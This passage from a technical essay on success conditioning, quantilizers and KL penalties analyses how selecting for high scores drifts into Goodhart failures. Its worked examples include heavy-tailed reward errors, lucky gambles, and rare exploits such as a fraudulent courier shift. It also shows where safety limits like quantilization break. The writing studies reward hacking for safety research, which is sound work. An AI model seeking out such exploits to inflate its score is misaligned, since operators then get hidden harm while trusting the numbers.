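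Experiments with language models also show that different methods can optimize by different amounts at the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning, using the same kinds of reward model. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to achieve a given amount of optimization and to reach the point where further optimization did harm. The paper concludes that KL is unsuitable for comparing different methods. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting the score, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially and add little KL.

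KL is still useful for other purposes. Beirami and colleagues say a small KL is desirable because it implies that a model has largely kept its original capabilities. Even in the invented case, the system behaves normally 62% of the time. KL is also convenient in training. The log ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so a program can calculate the penalty one token at a time.

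This penalty connects KL to exponential weighting. Developers often train a language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty proportional to KL. If Q_β is the exponentially weighted distribution, then for any distribution Q,

β × E_Q[U] − KL(Q‖D) = log Z − KL(Q‖Q_β)

The right-hand side is largest when its last term is zero, which happens only when Q equals Q_β. Training with a KL penalty therefore ideally produces exponential weighting, as Marks also shows in an appendix. He expects the two to have similar problems with a flawed score and proposes experiments to test whether a quantilizer does better.

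### The problem that success conditioning solves

A quantilizer has the highest average score for a given largest ratio, and exponential weighting has the highest for a given KL. Trust-region methods in reinforcement learning similarly improve a policy as much as possible while keeping it within a fixed distance, or radius, of the current one, because estimates based on the current policy's behavior become unreliable as the new policy moves away from it. Usually an engineer chooses the radius. Russo proves that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem in which chi-squared is the measure of distance and the data determine the radius.

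Take a single situation in which the base policy chooses among several actions. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success gives

π₊(a) = π₀(a) × P(success | a) / P(success)

where π₀ is the base policy and π₊ the conditioned one. An action that succeeds 20% more often than average becomes 20% more likely. Russo defines *action-influence* as a measure of how much the choice of action matters:

action-influence = (standard deviation of P(success | a) / average of P(success | a))²

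The standard deviation and average are over the actions as the base policy chooses them. In every situation, the following three quantities are equal:

- the relative improvement in the chance of success from using the conditioned policy for this one action
- the chi-squared divergence of the conditioned policy from the base policy
- the action-influence

The proof starts from the fact that any new policy's relative improvement is the average, over actions, of the change in the probability ratio multiplied by the action's relative advantage in success rate. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on averages of products, implies that this average is largest for changes of a given size when the two factors are proportional. If the permitted size equals that of the relative advantages, the best choice makes the factors equal, as Bayes' rule does. Over a whole run, the theorem adds up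 these quantities across situations, weighted by how often successful runs visit each one. The maximized quantity is a first-order estimate of the improvement, which leaves out how the new policy changes the situations it later meets. Russo shows separately that the actual chance of success never falls.

His example of a weak result is a choice between two slot machines, one that pays out 49.5% of the time and one that pays out 50.5%. The base policy plays each machine half the time and wins 50% of its games. Conditioning on a win shifts the split only to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the success rate to 50.005%. Always playing the better machine would give 50.5%, so conditioning achieves 1% of the possible gain. The relative improvement, the chi-squared divergence and the action-influence are all 0.0001. If the machines paid out 10% and 90% of the time instead, all three would be 0.64, and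 conditioning would raise the success rate from 50% to 82%.

When conditioning achieves little, then, it has barely changed the policy, and an operator can detect this without running the new policy or scoring new results. Comparing the two models' predictions on runs that already have labels gives the chi-squared divergence, and from it the first-order improvement. This works for exact conditioning, but a badly trained model could also move away from the base policy through error, which wouldn't indicate any improvement.

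The operator can still partly control the radius through the definition of success. If each choice is a whole trajectory with a known score, P(success | τ) is 1 for the selected fraction q and 0 for the rest, and all three quantities equal 1/q − 1, the same chi-squared value as in the table. Choosing the top 5% sets the radius at 19, and the top 1% sets it at 99. Russo also analyzes score thresholds as substitutes for the real objective, which can increase the improvement or work against it.

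His guarantee of improvement applies to whatever the operator counts as success. If the courier company counts any shift with at least 145 scans as a success, conditioning raises the chance of success from 5% to 100%, which is the relative improvement of 19 that the theorem gives. It also makes the fraudulent shift 20 times as likely, because that shift also has at least 145 scans.

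## How a stronger condition brings exploitation back

Asking for a higher score makes good trajectories more likely, but also trajectories whose scores overstate their quality. These errors can reduce the gain or turn it into a loss. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can stop tracking a goal. Causal Goodhart involves someone intervening on the measure's causes, and adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only a threshold on the measure, so both can arise whenever an operator conditions on success.

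### Selecting for measurement error

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high measurement also selects for error in that measurement. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but the team will play worse than its height suggests, because height is only part of what makes a good player.

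A trajectory's proxy score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error in its score. The error is the same as the hidden cost, except that it can now be negative. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since the two have the same distribution, on average half of any score is true value and half is error.

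| Selected fraction q | Average score | Average true value | Average true value if the operator could rank by it | Correlation of score and true value within the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 | 0.25 |

Asking for the top 10% raises the average true value by 1.24, and the next two tenfold reductions in q add 0.64 and 0.50. The gains shrink because high values of a normal variable quickly become rare, and they would shrink even with a perfect score. The average true value never falls, because it stays at half of the average score, which keeps rising.

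The last column could mislead an operator who takes a falling correlation as a sign of harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors the correlation within the selected group approaches zero as the condition gets stronger, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the true value keeps rising.

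They also allow the error to depend on the true value. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, then for a high threshold m the average true value of the selected group is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is m/2, as in the table. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that assumption, selection can do harm even when everything is normally distributed. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. This happens because the score mostly measures an error that tends to be largest for the worst trajectories.

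A Bayesian correction, which adjusts each score for the noise it probably contains, removes the disappointment but may not improve the choice. In the table's example, it halves every score, so the ranking and the selected group stay the same. It does help in a case Demski and Garrabrant describe, where the score is the true value plus or minus 10, with even odds. Nearly all scores then lie close to either 10 or −10, so we can tell which error occurred and subtract it. The top 10% by raw score have an average true value of 1.40, compared with about 1.75 for the top 10% by corrected score.

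Gao and colleagues expect some causal errors to have the same effect as random ones. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are often long, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

### Errors with heavy tails

The benign result depends on large errors being extremely rare. With normally distributed errors, a score of 10 nearly always comes from a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5. That combination is about 70 billion times more likely than a true value of 0 and an error of 10.

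A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are an example. When an error of this kind is added to an ordinary true value, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what this implies for conditioning on a score of at least t. They assume that:

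- the error and the true value are independent
- the true value has a finite average
- the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x approaches twice the chance that one of them exceeds x
- the true value has a much lighter tail, so that tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero for some p greater than 1

Under these assumptions, the average true value of the selected trajectories returns to that of the base distribution as t increases:

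E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

This happens because the tail of the error is nearly flat at high values. A trajectory with a true value of 2 needs an error of t − 2 to reach the threshold, and one with a true value of 0 needs an error of t. When t is very large, these errors are almost equally likely, so reaching the threshold gives almost no information about the true value. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the selected behavior is no worse than imitation. They also prove that the opposite happens when the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit. The average true value then grows without limit as t increases.

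El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out what happens on the way to the limit when the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average true value rises to a plateau with exponential errors, which lie on the border between light and heavy tails, but rises and then falls with power-law errors. The table below illustrates this with calculated values. Both kinds of error average 0.15, and the power-law error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³ for x above 0.1.

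| q | Average true value, exponential errors | Average true value, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.01% | 0.85 | 0.61 |

At q = 10%, the power-law score looks better because its errors usually vary less. Its weakness appears only at much smaller values of q.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule that selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value in the base distribution. With a correlation of 0.99, q could go as low as 14%, and lowering it to 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be much too cautious. In the power-law example, the correlation is 0.96, so the rule's limit is 30%, where the average true value is 0.84, but the average peaks at 0.92 when q is about 7%. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases,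 where the true value also follows a power law, the rule's limit is one in 256, but harm begins only when q is around one in four million. If the true value has the heavier tail, the score remains an excellent guide however small q becomes.

In a numerical calculation with log-normal errors, they also found a stranger pattern in which the true value rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level. They caution that the computation may be unreliable. Even if it is correct, the second rise can't last. Log-normal errors satisfy the conditions of the theorem by Kwa and colleagues, so the average true value must eventually return to its starting point.

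### Heavy tails and KL penalties

Heavy tails create a worse problem for KL penalties, the main subject of *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, policies can reach arbitrarily high average scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

The construction makes extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ under the base distribution. A system that scores above 10,000 once in 1,000 runs, and otherwise follows that distribution, raises its average score by about 10 or more. Its KL from the base distribution is only 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires a KL of only about 0.0003 nats. When the true value has light tails, such a small KL barely changes its average, so the higher score brings almost no real benefit.

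A limit on the largest probability ratio would prevent this. The first system makes scores above 10,000 a billion times more likely, and conditioning on a top fraction q could do that only if q were one in a billion or less. Exponential weighting doesn't define a distribution here, because the average of exp(βU) is infinite for every positive β.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say these are only one family of high-scoring policies and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They point out that a bounded score prevents the problem. Researchers who train systems on Atari games already limit each reward to the range from −1 to 1. For a stock-trading system, such a limit would remove the incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

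Top-fraction conditioning depends only on the order of the scores, so bounding them affects the selection only if it creates ties. If the courier company counted at most 145 scans per shift, its 50 best shifts would tie, and q = 0.05 would be the strongest condition available.

To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues generated 16,000 short texts with Llama 7B-chat, a small language model, and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They tested only two fairly small reward models and didn't search every possible text, so the evidence is limited. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove,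 that the errors are light-tailed.

These measurements are puzzling. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening a KL penalty should increase the true value without limit. But Gao and colleagues found that too much optimization made the true value fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of it.

### Errors that depend on the true value

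If the error is independent of the true value, conditioning on a score above a threshold never lowers the average true value below that of the base distribution, whatever the shape of the tails. A trajectory with a higher true value needs a smaller error to reach the threshold, so it is at least as likely to reach it as one with a lower true value. In the power-law example, a very strong condition is worse than a moderate one but still no worse than imitation. Conditioning can do worse than imitation only if high errors tend to occur with low true values.

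Even mild dependence between the error and the true value can stop the gains. Kwa and colleagues take a normally distributed true value and a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, but let the error occur only when the true value lies between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. Yet a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre trajectory with an error of about 9 than from a true value of 10. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value approaches zero as the threshold rises. The gains do stop, but the limit should be 1, because among the trajectories with errors, those with a true value near 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold.

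Majka and El-Mhamdi study a stronger dependence, in which the true value can't be negative and the largest errors tend to occur when it is near zero. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected group falls toward zero, the worst possible result. They find that it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because the same threshold then selects a smaller fraction, q. This doesn't contradict the usual warning about heavy tails, because the difference disappears when the strength of the condition is measured by q instead of the threshold. Once q is small enough, the average true value is approximately q for every tail shape they consider.

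El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the loss can also be unlimited. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is thicker for worse trajectories. As q approaches zero, the average true value falls toward minus infinity. Measuring the error's average and variance separately for good and bad trajectories wouldn't reveal the danger.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies this work to training as a whole. It treats training as a process that could produce many different models, and represents stronger optimization by conditioning on the top fraction α of those models, ranked by the training objective. α plays the same role as q, but applies to whole models instead of trajectories. The paper distinguishes three regimes: benign, where optimization remains useful; weak, where it stops helping; and strong, where more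 of it reduces the true value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the true value falls to its minimum, so the power-law example above is weak by their definition but strong by Maier and colleagues' definition.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't tell in advance which regime they are in, because no one can express a general-purpose system's true value mathematically, so no one knows the tail of the error either. They consider the strong regime a plausible default, since the training objective leaves so much unconstrained, and conclude that developers need a limit on optimization. The claim about the default is a judgment, and the theorems behind it cover a handful of distributions, most with independent errors. The uncertainty about tails is real, but a stopping point can be safe without being the best one. Taylor's guarantee uses only the average hidden cost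 of ordinary behavior, so an operator who can bound that average can choose a q without knowing the tail.

### Rare exploits at the top of the ranking

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the score and the true value are related differently than in ordinary cases. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. A simple rule fitted to ordinary data may leave out terms that are small there but large in the cases that selection reaches. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low because the wind is faster than it was built to measure. According to Demski and Garrabrant, this can happen with little or no warning, because the score may show no fault under weak optimization.

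For a success-conditioned model, the change can come from a rare exploit in the base distribution. Let δ be its base probability, and suppose it always scores high enough to meet the success condition S. By Bayes' rule,

P(exploit | S) = P(S | exploit) × P(exploit) / P(S) = 1 × δ / q = δ / q

as long as q is at least δ. The fraudulent courier shift has δ = 1/1,000, so at q = 0.05 it makes up one fiftieth of the selected shifts. When q equals δ, the selected behavior consists entirely of the exploit.

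The following example is a calculation for illustration and doesn't come from an experiment. Honest trajectories have scores that follow a standard normal distribution and equal their true values exactly, so there is no measurement error. One trajectory in 10,000 is an exploit with a score of 5 and a true value of −10. Fewer than one honest trajectory in three million scores above 5, so we can treat the exploit as always at the top. If z is the score threshold and φ the standard normal density, the average true value of the selected group is

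[(1 − δ) × φ(z) − 10δ] / q

| q | Share of exploits (δ / q) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.69 | 2.54 |
| 0.4% | 2.5% | 3.02 | 2.65 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.56 | 2.06 |
| 0.05% | 20% | 3.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.02% | 50% | 4.48 | −3.02 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 5.00 | −10.00 |

The average true value peaks when q is between 0.4% and 0.5%. Tightening the condition removes the trajectories just above the threshold, which are all honest. This raises the average only while their true value is below it. Past the peak, the removed trajectories are better than the average, so it falls. If q is below about 0.037%, the operator would do better with plain imitation.

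Neither the average score, which rises in every row, nor the base correlation predicts the loss. The score and the true value have a correlation of 0.99 in this example and 0.71 in the example with normal measurement error, yet only this example has a loss. An exploit this rare hardly affects the correlation across ordinary behavior, but it can make up half of what a strong condition selects.

In this example, the hidden cost equals Taylor's 1/q limit because all of it lies in the selected fraction. The exploit has a hidden cost of 15, which averages 0.0015 over the base distribution and 0.15 at q = 1%. As q approaches δ, the limit approaches 15. The limit is still correct, but a system that uses the exploit every time would satisfy it.

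With independent normal errors, the same limit is far above the actual average error. Errors that raise the score contribute an average of 0.40 over the base distribution, so the limit at q = 1% is 40, but the average error in the selected group is 1.88. Normal errors are spread across the whole distribution, and selecting the top 1% concentrates them only slightly, while the exploit's hidden harm lies entirely at the top of the ranking.

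An operator who knew the base average of 0.0015 could still find the best q, because Taylor's guarantee, the average score minus 0.0015/q, equals the true value in every row of the table. An operator who assumed that ordinary behavior had no hidden cost would choose the smallest q available. Demski and Garrabrant compare the strength of quantilization to a knob that seems to improve performance as the operator turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the example, reducing q from 10% to 0.4% raises the true value by 0.9, and reducing it further to 0.02% lowers the true value by almost 5.7.

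The best q depends on how harmful the exploit is, which can't be determined from the scores. If the exploit's true value were −1,000 instead of −10, every average score in the table would stay the same, but the best q would be about 18%, with an average true value of 0.90. Asking for the top 1% would give an average true value of −7.4. The best q also depends on how rare the exploit is. If the exploit kept its true value of −10 but were 100 times rarer, the best q would be about 0.006%, which would select only exploits in the original example.

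## When a high score is partly luck

A model can copy the actions in a successful run but not the events outside its control. If a courier had a record day because the roads were empty, taking the same route in heavy traffic won't produce the same result. When outcomes depend on chance, asking for a high score selects lucky runs as well as skillful ones, and the model imitates the actions in both.

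*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One always scores 10 points. The other is a gamble that scores 100 points 1% of the time and otherwise nothing. If the operator requests 100, the highest score in the data, the model always gambles, because it correctly predicts that a run scoring 100 took the gamble. It then averages 1 point instead of 10, since nearly every run that gambles scores nothing.

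Conditioning multiplies each action's probability by the chance that the action leads to the requested score. For a very high score, that chance depends on the best outcomes the action can produce and hardly at all on its average outcome. Conditioning can therefore raise the probability of a volatile action more than that of a reliably good one.

### Which requests a model can meet

A model can gamble even when asked for a modest score. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which three actions appear equally often in the data. One always scores 1 point, and the other two are gambles that lose points on average. One gamble scores 1 point half the time but averages −2.5. A perfect model asked for 1 point takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the first action always meets the request. More data wouldn't help, because the model's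 predictions are already correct.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably deliver a requested outcome only if, given the past and the actions taken, the environment's random events are as likely in runs with that outcome as in runs without it. The score fails this test in the gambling example because the gamble always wins in the runs that scored 1 point. The problem had been hidden because developers usually test these models on simulated robots and Atari games, which involve little or no chance.

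A small amount of chance may do little damage, depending on how rare the requested score is. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, consider a task with H steps, each worth at most one point. Let ε be the largest chance that a step turns out differently than usual, and let α be the smallest share of runs, from any starting point, that have exactly the requested score. If the operator lowers the request as points come in, as the Decision Transformer does, then

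average shortfall from the request ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The term 1/α is the largest probability ratio for an exact-score request. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each has a one in 10,000 chance (ε) of going differently than usual. If 5% of runs have the requested score, the average shortfall is at most 0.22 points. If only one run in 1,000 has it, the limit is 10.02 points, which is more than the highest possible score, so it guarantees nothing. If ε is zero, a model asked for the best achievable score obtains it, as long as the data contain runs with that score.

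In another of their examples, no request leads to the best policy. A good slot machine pays 1 point 90% of the time, and a bad one pays 1 point 10% of the time. The good machine accounts for 10% of the recorded plays and the bad one for the rest. Each machine therefore supplies half the recorded wins, so a model asked for a win plays each half the time. Yang and colleagues got the same result when they filtered the data for wins and trained an imitator on what was left.

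The model in this example still improves on the records, winning 50% of the time instead of 18%. This fits Russo's proof that success conditioning never lowers the chance of success. Luck limits the gain when the outcome is a win or a loss, but it can make the model do worse than the records when the operator cares about the average of a graded score and defines success as exceeding a threshold.

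### Thresholds that help and thresholds that hurt

Russo proposes a way to condition on a graded score without favoring volatility. The operator rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then randomly labels each run a success with probability equal to its rescaled score. A run with a rescaled score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. The operator draws each label once and trains the model on the labels as usual. An action's chance of success then equals its average rescaled score, so conditioning favors actions in proportion to their averages. Russo calls these labels faithful because maximizing the chance of success is the same as maximizing the average score.

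A threshold replaces the average score with the chance of exceeding some level. Russo gives an exact formula for how this changes the average gain from choosing a single action:

gain with the threshold / gain with faithful labels = amplification × alignment

Action-influence measures how much the choice of action affects success, and amplification is the square root of the ratio of the two action-influences. Amplification is high if the chance of exceeding the threshold differs greatly between actions. Alignment is the correlation, across actions, between that chance and the average score. A threshold does better than faithful labels if its amplification more than makes up for any loss of alignment. If alignment is negative, the threshold lowers the average score.

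His example has 100 slot machines with rewards between 0 and 1, and a base policy that plays each equally often. One machine averages 0.9 and nearly always pays close to that. The other 99 average 0.5 but tend to pay close to either 0 or 1. The table shows values calculated for a simplified version in which the rewards of those 99 machines all follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution.

| Success condition | q | Share of plays on the good machine | Average reward | Gain relative to faithful labels |
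|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0% | 0.504 | 0 |
| Faithful labels | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 | 1 |
| Reward above 0.5 | 50% | 2.0% | 0.508 | 1.2 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 | 2.6 |
| Reward above 0.95 | 14% | 1.7% | 0.507 | 0.9 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 6% | 0.2% | 0.501 | −1.0 |

The good machine exceeds 0.8 on 92% of plays, compared with 30% for the others, so this threshold separates them well. But the good machine exceeds 0.99 on only 1.5% of plays, compared with 6.4% for the others. The highest threshold therefore changes the policy about as much as faithful labels do, but in the wrong direction. Russo's original version shows the same pattern, with moderately high thresholds doing much better than faithful labels and extreme ones doing worse than the base policy.

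The loss occurs even though q = 6% is not a very strong condition and the reward is exactly what the operator wants. An action's true value is its average reward, and luck is the difference between that average and the reward on a particular play. Luck therefore has the same effect here as an error in the score. As with other errors, a threshold can do worse than imitation only if luck depends on the action, as it does here.

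Faithful labels avoid this loss but often barely change the policy. Their effect also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the base policy in Yang and colleagues' example takes the two actions equally often. On a scale from 0 to 100, the sure action succeeds 10% of the time and the gamble 1%, so the conditioned model takes the sure action 91% of the time. If the scale ran from −100 to 100, those chances would be 55% and 50.5%, and the model would take the sure action only 52% of the time.

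In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) extend the method to rewards that arrive throughout a run, including rewards that count for less the later they arrive. They multiply each action's probability by its expected future reward, then divide by the average of that reward over all actions. They prove that, under assumptions that include nonnegative rewards, this never lowers the expected reward from any situation.

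### How step-by-step prediction breaks the limit on hidden cost

Chance also undermines the safety argument for quantilizers, even if the success labels are faithful. Taylor's limit depends on no trajectory becoming more than 1/q times likelier. A quantilizer that selected whole trajectories would satisfy this, but a model in a world with chance can select only its own actions. Applied to a situation s within a run, Russo's formula for the conditioned policy becomes

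π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here V(s) is the base policy's chance of success from situation s, and Q(s, a) is its chance of success once it has taken action a. (This Q is a probability of success, unlike the distribution Q in earlier formulas.) The environment's random events are equally likely under both policies, so they cancel out of a trajectory's probability ratio, which leaves

[Q(s₁, a₁) / V(s₁)] × [Q(s₂, a₂) / V(s₂)] × …

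If each action fully determines the next situation, the chance of success just after one action is the same as the chance just before the next, so Q(s₁, a₁) equals V(s₂). Each numerator then cancels the next denominator, and a successful run has a ratio of 1/V(s₁), or 1/q. For example, if the chance of success rises from 10% to 20%, then to 50% and then to 100%, the factors are 2, 2.5 and 2, and their product is 10.

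When outcomes depend partly on chance, bad luck after the first action can make V(s₂) far lower than Q(s₁, a₁). The numerator and denominator then no longer cancel, so the ratio can exceed 1/q. The model is still conditioned on success, which is now rare, so it switches to whatever unusual behavior leads to success from there.

The following example is a calculation for illustration. Ordinary behavior succeeds 10% of the time overall. At the start, a fair coin determines whether the model faces a good state, where ordinary behavior succeeds 19.9% of the time, or a bad state, where it succeeds 0.1% of the time. After the coin toss, only the model's actions matter. In the bad state, half of the successes come from an exploit that always works and that ordinary behavior uses 0.05% of the time. When the model reaches the bad state and assumes success, it uses the exploit with probability

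0.05% × 100% / 0.1% = 50%

This is 1,000 times the base rate, although 1/q is only 10.

| | Ordinary behavior | Successful runs in the records | Conditioned model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the bad state | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Runs that use the exploit | 0.025% | 0.25% | 25% |
| Exploit use relative to ordinary behavior | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

Taylor's limit holds for the successful runs in the records, which seldom include the bad state because success there is rare. But the real coin puts the model in the bad state half the time. If the exploit has a hidden cost of 100 and no other action has one, ordinary behavior has an average hidden cost of 0.025, so the limit at q = 10% would be 0.25. The model's average is 25.

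Russo's guarantee of improvement still holds in this example, because the exploit counts as success. The chance of success rises from 10% to 100% and doesn't fall in either state, but the guarantee doesn't limit hidden harm.

Comparing the two models' predictions on recorded successes wouldn't reveal the problem, because only 0.5% of successful runs visit the bad state. The chi-squared divergence is 999 in the bad state and about 4 in the good one, so the average over recorded successes is 9, the same as for a true quantilizer at q = 10%. If the operator instead compared the models on new runs of the conditioned model, for instance in a simulator, the average would be about 500.

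Training errors can make matters worse. Of 10,000 successful runs, only about 50 would pass through the bad state, and about 25 of those would use the exploit. The model would have few examples of a state in which it spends half its time. Russo's limit on the effect of training errors grows with the square root of the largest factor by which the deployed model visits a situation more often than successful runs do. That factor is 100 here, so the limit is ten times as loose as it would be without chance.

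### Why text generation escapes, and when it doesn't

In text generation, each token fully determines the next situation, so the factors cancel. No answer can become more than 1/V(s₁) times as likely as it was before, where s₁ is the prompt.

This limit applies to each prompt separately. If the operator uses one standard of success for all prompts, the choice of prompt acts like the coin in the example, with an easy prompt as the good state and a hard prompt as the bad one. With the same chances of success, the overall success rate would be 10%, but the model would use the exploit on half of the hard prompts. If the operator instead defined success as a score in the top 10% of answers to the same prompt, no answer could become more than 10 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling also compares answers to the same prompt, so it has a similar limit of n.

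Chance also plays a part when a language model interacts with anything outside its own text. Paster and colleagues mention conversation as a task that involves chance, since the model doesn't choose the other person's replies. Nor does an agent choose what a web search or a program returns. If a reply or result makes ordinary success unlikely, an agent that still assumes success is in the same position as the model after an unlucky coin toss.

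### Conditioning only on what the model controls

Paster and colleagues' own solution, ESPER, replaces a run's score with the average score of similar runs. One network sorts the runs into clusters, and another tries to predict what the environment will do next from those clusters. Training pushes the first network to form clusters that don't help with that prediction but still carry information about the actions. In the gambling example, each cluster might contain all the runs that took one particular action. ESPER then labels every run with its cluster's average score, and the operator requests a high average.

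They tested this on three tasks where the highest possible average score was 1. The results below are each method's best, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Decision Transformer | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Yang and colleagues use a similar method called dichotomy of control. Their model conditions on a learned summary of the rest of the run. Training penalizes any information in the summary about the next reward or situation that the past and the current action don't already provide. The summary can therefore describe what the player will do but not how lucky they will be. To act, the program draws several summaries at random, estimates the average score that goes with each, and conditions on the best one.

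They prove that if the penalty fully removes this information and the model has learned the data exactly, the model's average score equals the estimate. With two slot machines like the ones above, the method almost always played the better one. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a game in which the player may slip on ice and move in an unintended direction. When the data came from poor play, the Decision Transformer did little better than imitation, while dichotomy of control still learned a reasonable policy.

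The proof also implies a limit on hidden harm. Under the same conditions, the model's runs for a given summary follow the same distribution as the recorded runs with that summary. If the program draws K summaries from the distribution in the data and uses the best, no summary becomes more than K times as likely as it was in the data, and so neither does any run. Taylor's limit then applies with K in place of 1/q, even when outcomes depend partly on chance. With K = 10, the model in the coin example would use the exploit in at most 0.25% of runs. But trained networks meet these conditions only approximately, so some runs could become more than K times as likely.

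An operator could also enforce the limit directly while the model runs. A program would track the product of the probability ratios of the actions so far. If the next prediction could push the product above 1/q, the program would use the base model's predictions for the rest of the run. In the coin example, the model would then behave normally in the bad state, which would keep the exploit rare but make the model fail 99.9% of the time there.

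### Choosing a whole policy

Quantilal control deals with chance by including it in the original problem. The designer describes the task as a finite set of states, with known probabilities of moving from one to another under each action. Every state may carry an unknown penalty, and the designer assumes only that the average penalty under a trusted reference policy is limited. The method then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result, which is the one that maximizes

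average reward − η × (largest ratio of state visits)

The ratio compares how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each state, giving later visits less weight. η reflects how large the unknown penalties might be. Because the ratio counts actual visits, it includes the effects of chance. Suppose that using the exploit in the coin example leads to a state that nothing else leads to. A policy that visits no state more than 10 times as often as ordinary behavior could then use the exploit in at most 0.5% of its visits to the bad state, compared with 50% for the success-conditioned model.

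The quantilal policy generally isn't equivalent to sampling from a top fraction of anything, so an operator can't obtain it by conditioning a predictor on a high score. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find one exactly in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. But that size includes the number of states, and for a language model every possible text is a separate state.

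## What happens in trained models as the request rises

The formulas so far describe an exact predictor. A trained network only approximates one, so requesting a high score may select more weakly or more strongly than the formulas predict, or not at all. Some researchers have tested this by comparing the score they requested with the score the model achieved. Others have strengthened the selection on a flawed score and measured how the true value changed.

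### Requested and achieved scores

Chen and colleagues requested a wide range of scores from the Decision Transformer and plotted the average score it achieved for each. If the environment involved no chance, an exact predictor would achieve every score requested, and the plot would be a diagonal line. Requested and achieved scores were highly correlated on every task they plotted. The results lay almost on the diagonal in Pong and with the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker.

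Later tests were less favorable. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, trained the same kind of model to control a simulated four-legged robot and ran it 100 times for each of several requested scores. The program subtracts points from the request as the robot earns them, so the remainder should be zero at the end of a run. The remainder ended far below zero for every request, so the robot scored well above the request each time. An operator who requests a moderate score to limit selection would then get stronger selection than intended.

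Tanaka and colleagues traced the problem to how a transformer combines its inputs. It gives each earlier input a weight, and the weights add up to one. In the first layer of their model, most of the weight went to the robot's situation and very little to the requested score. They built a version that handles the requested score separately, so that it always affects the action. They report that this version reduced the gap between requested and achieved scores by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games.

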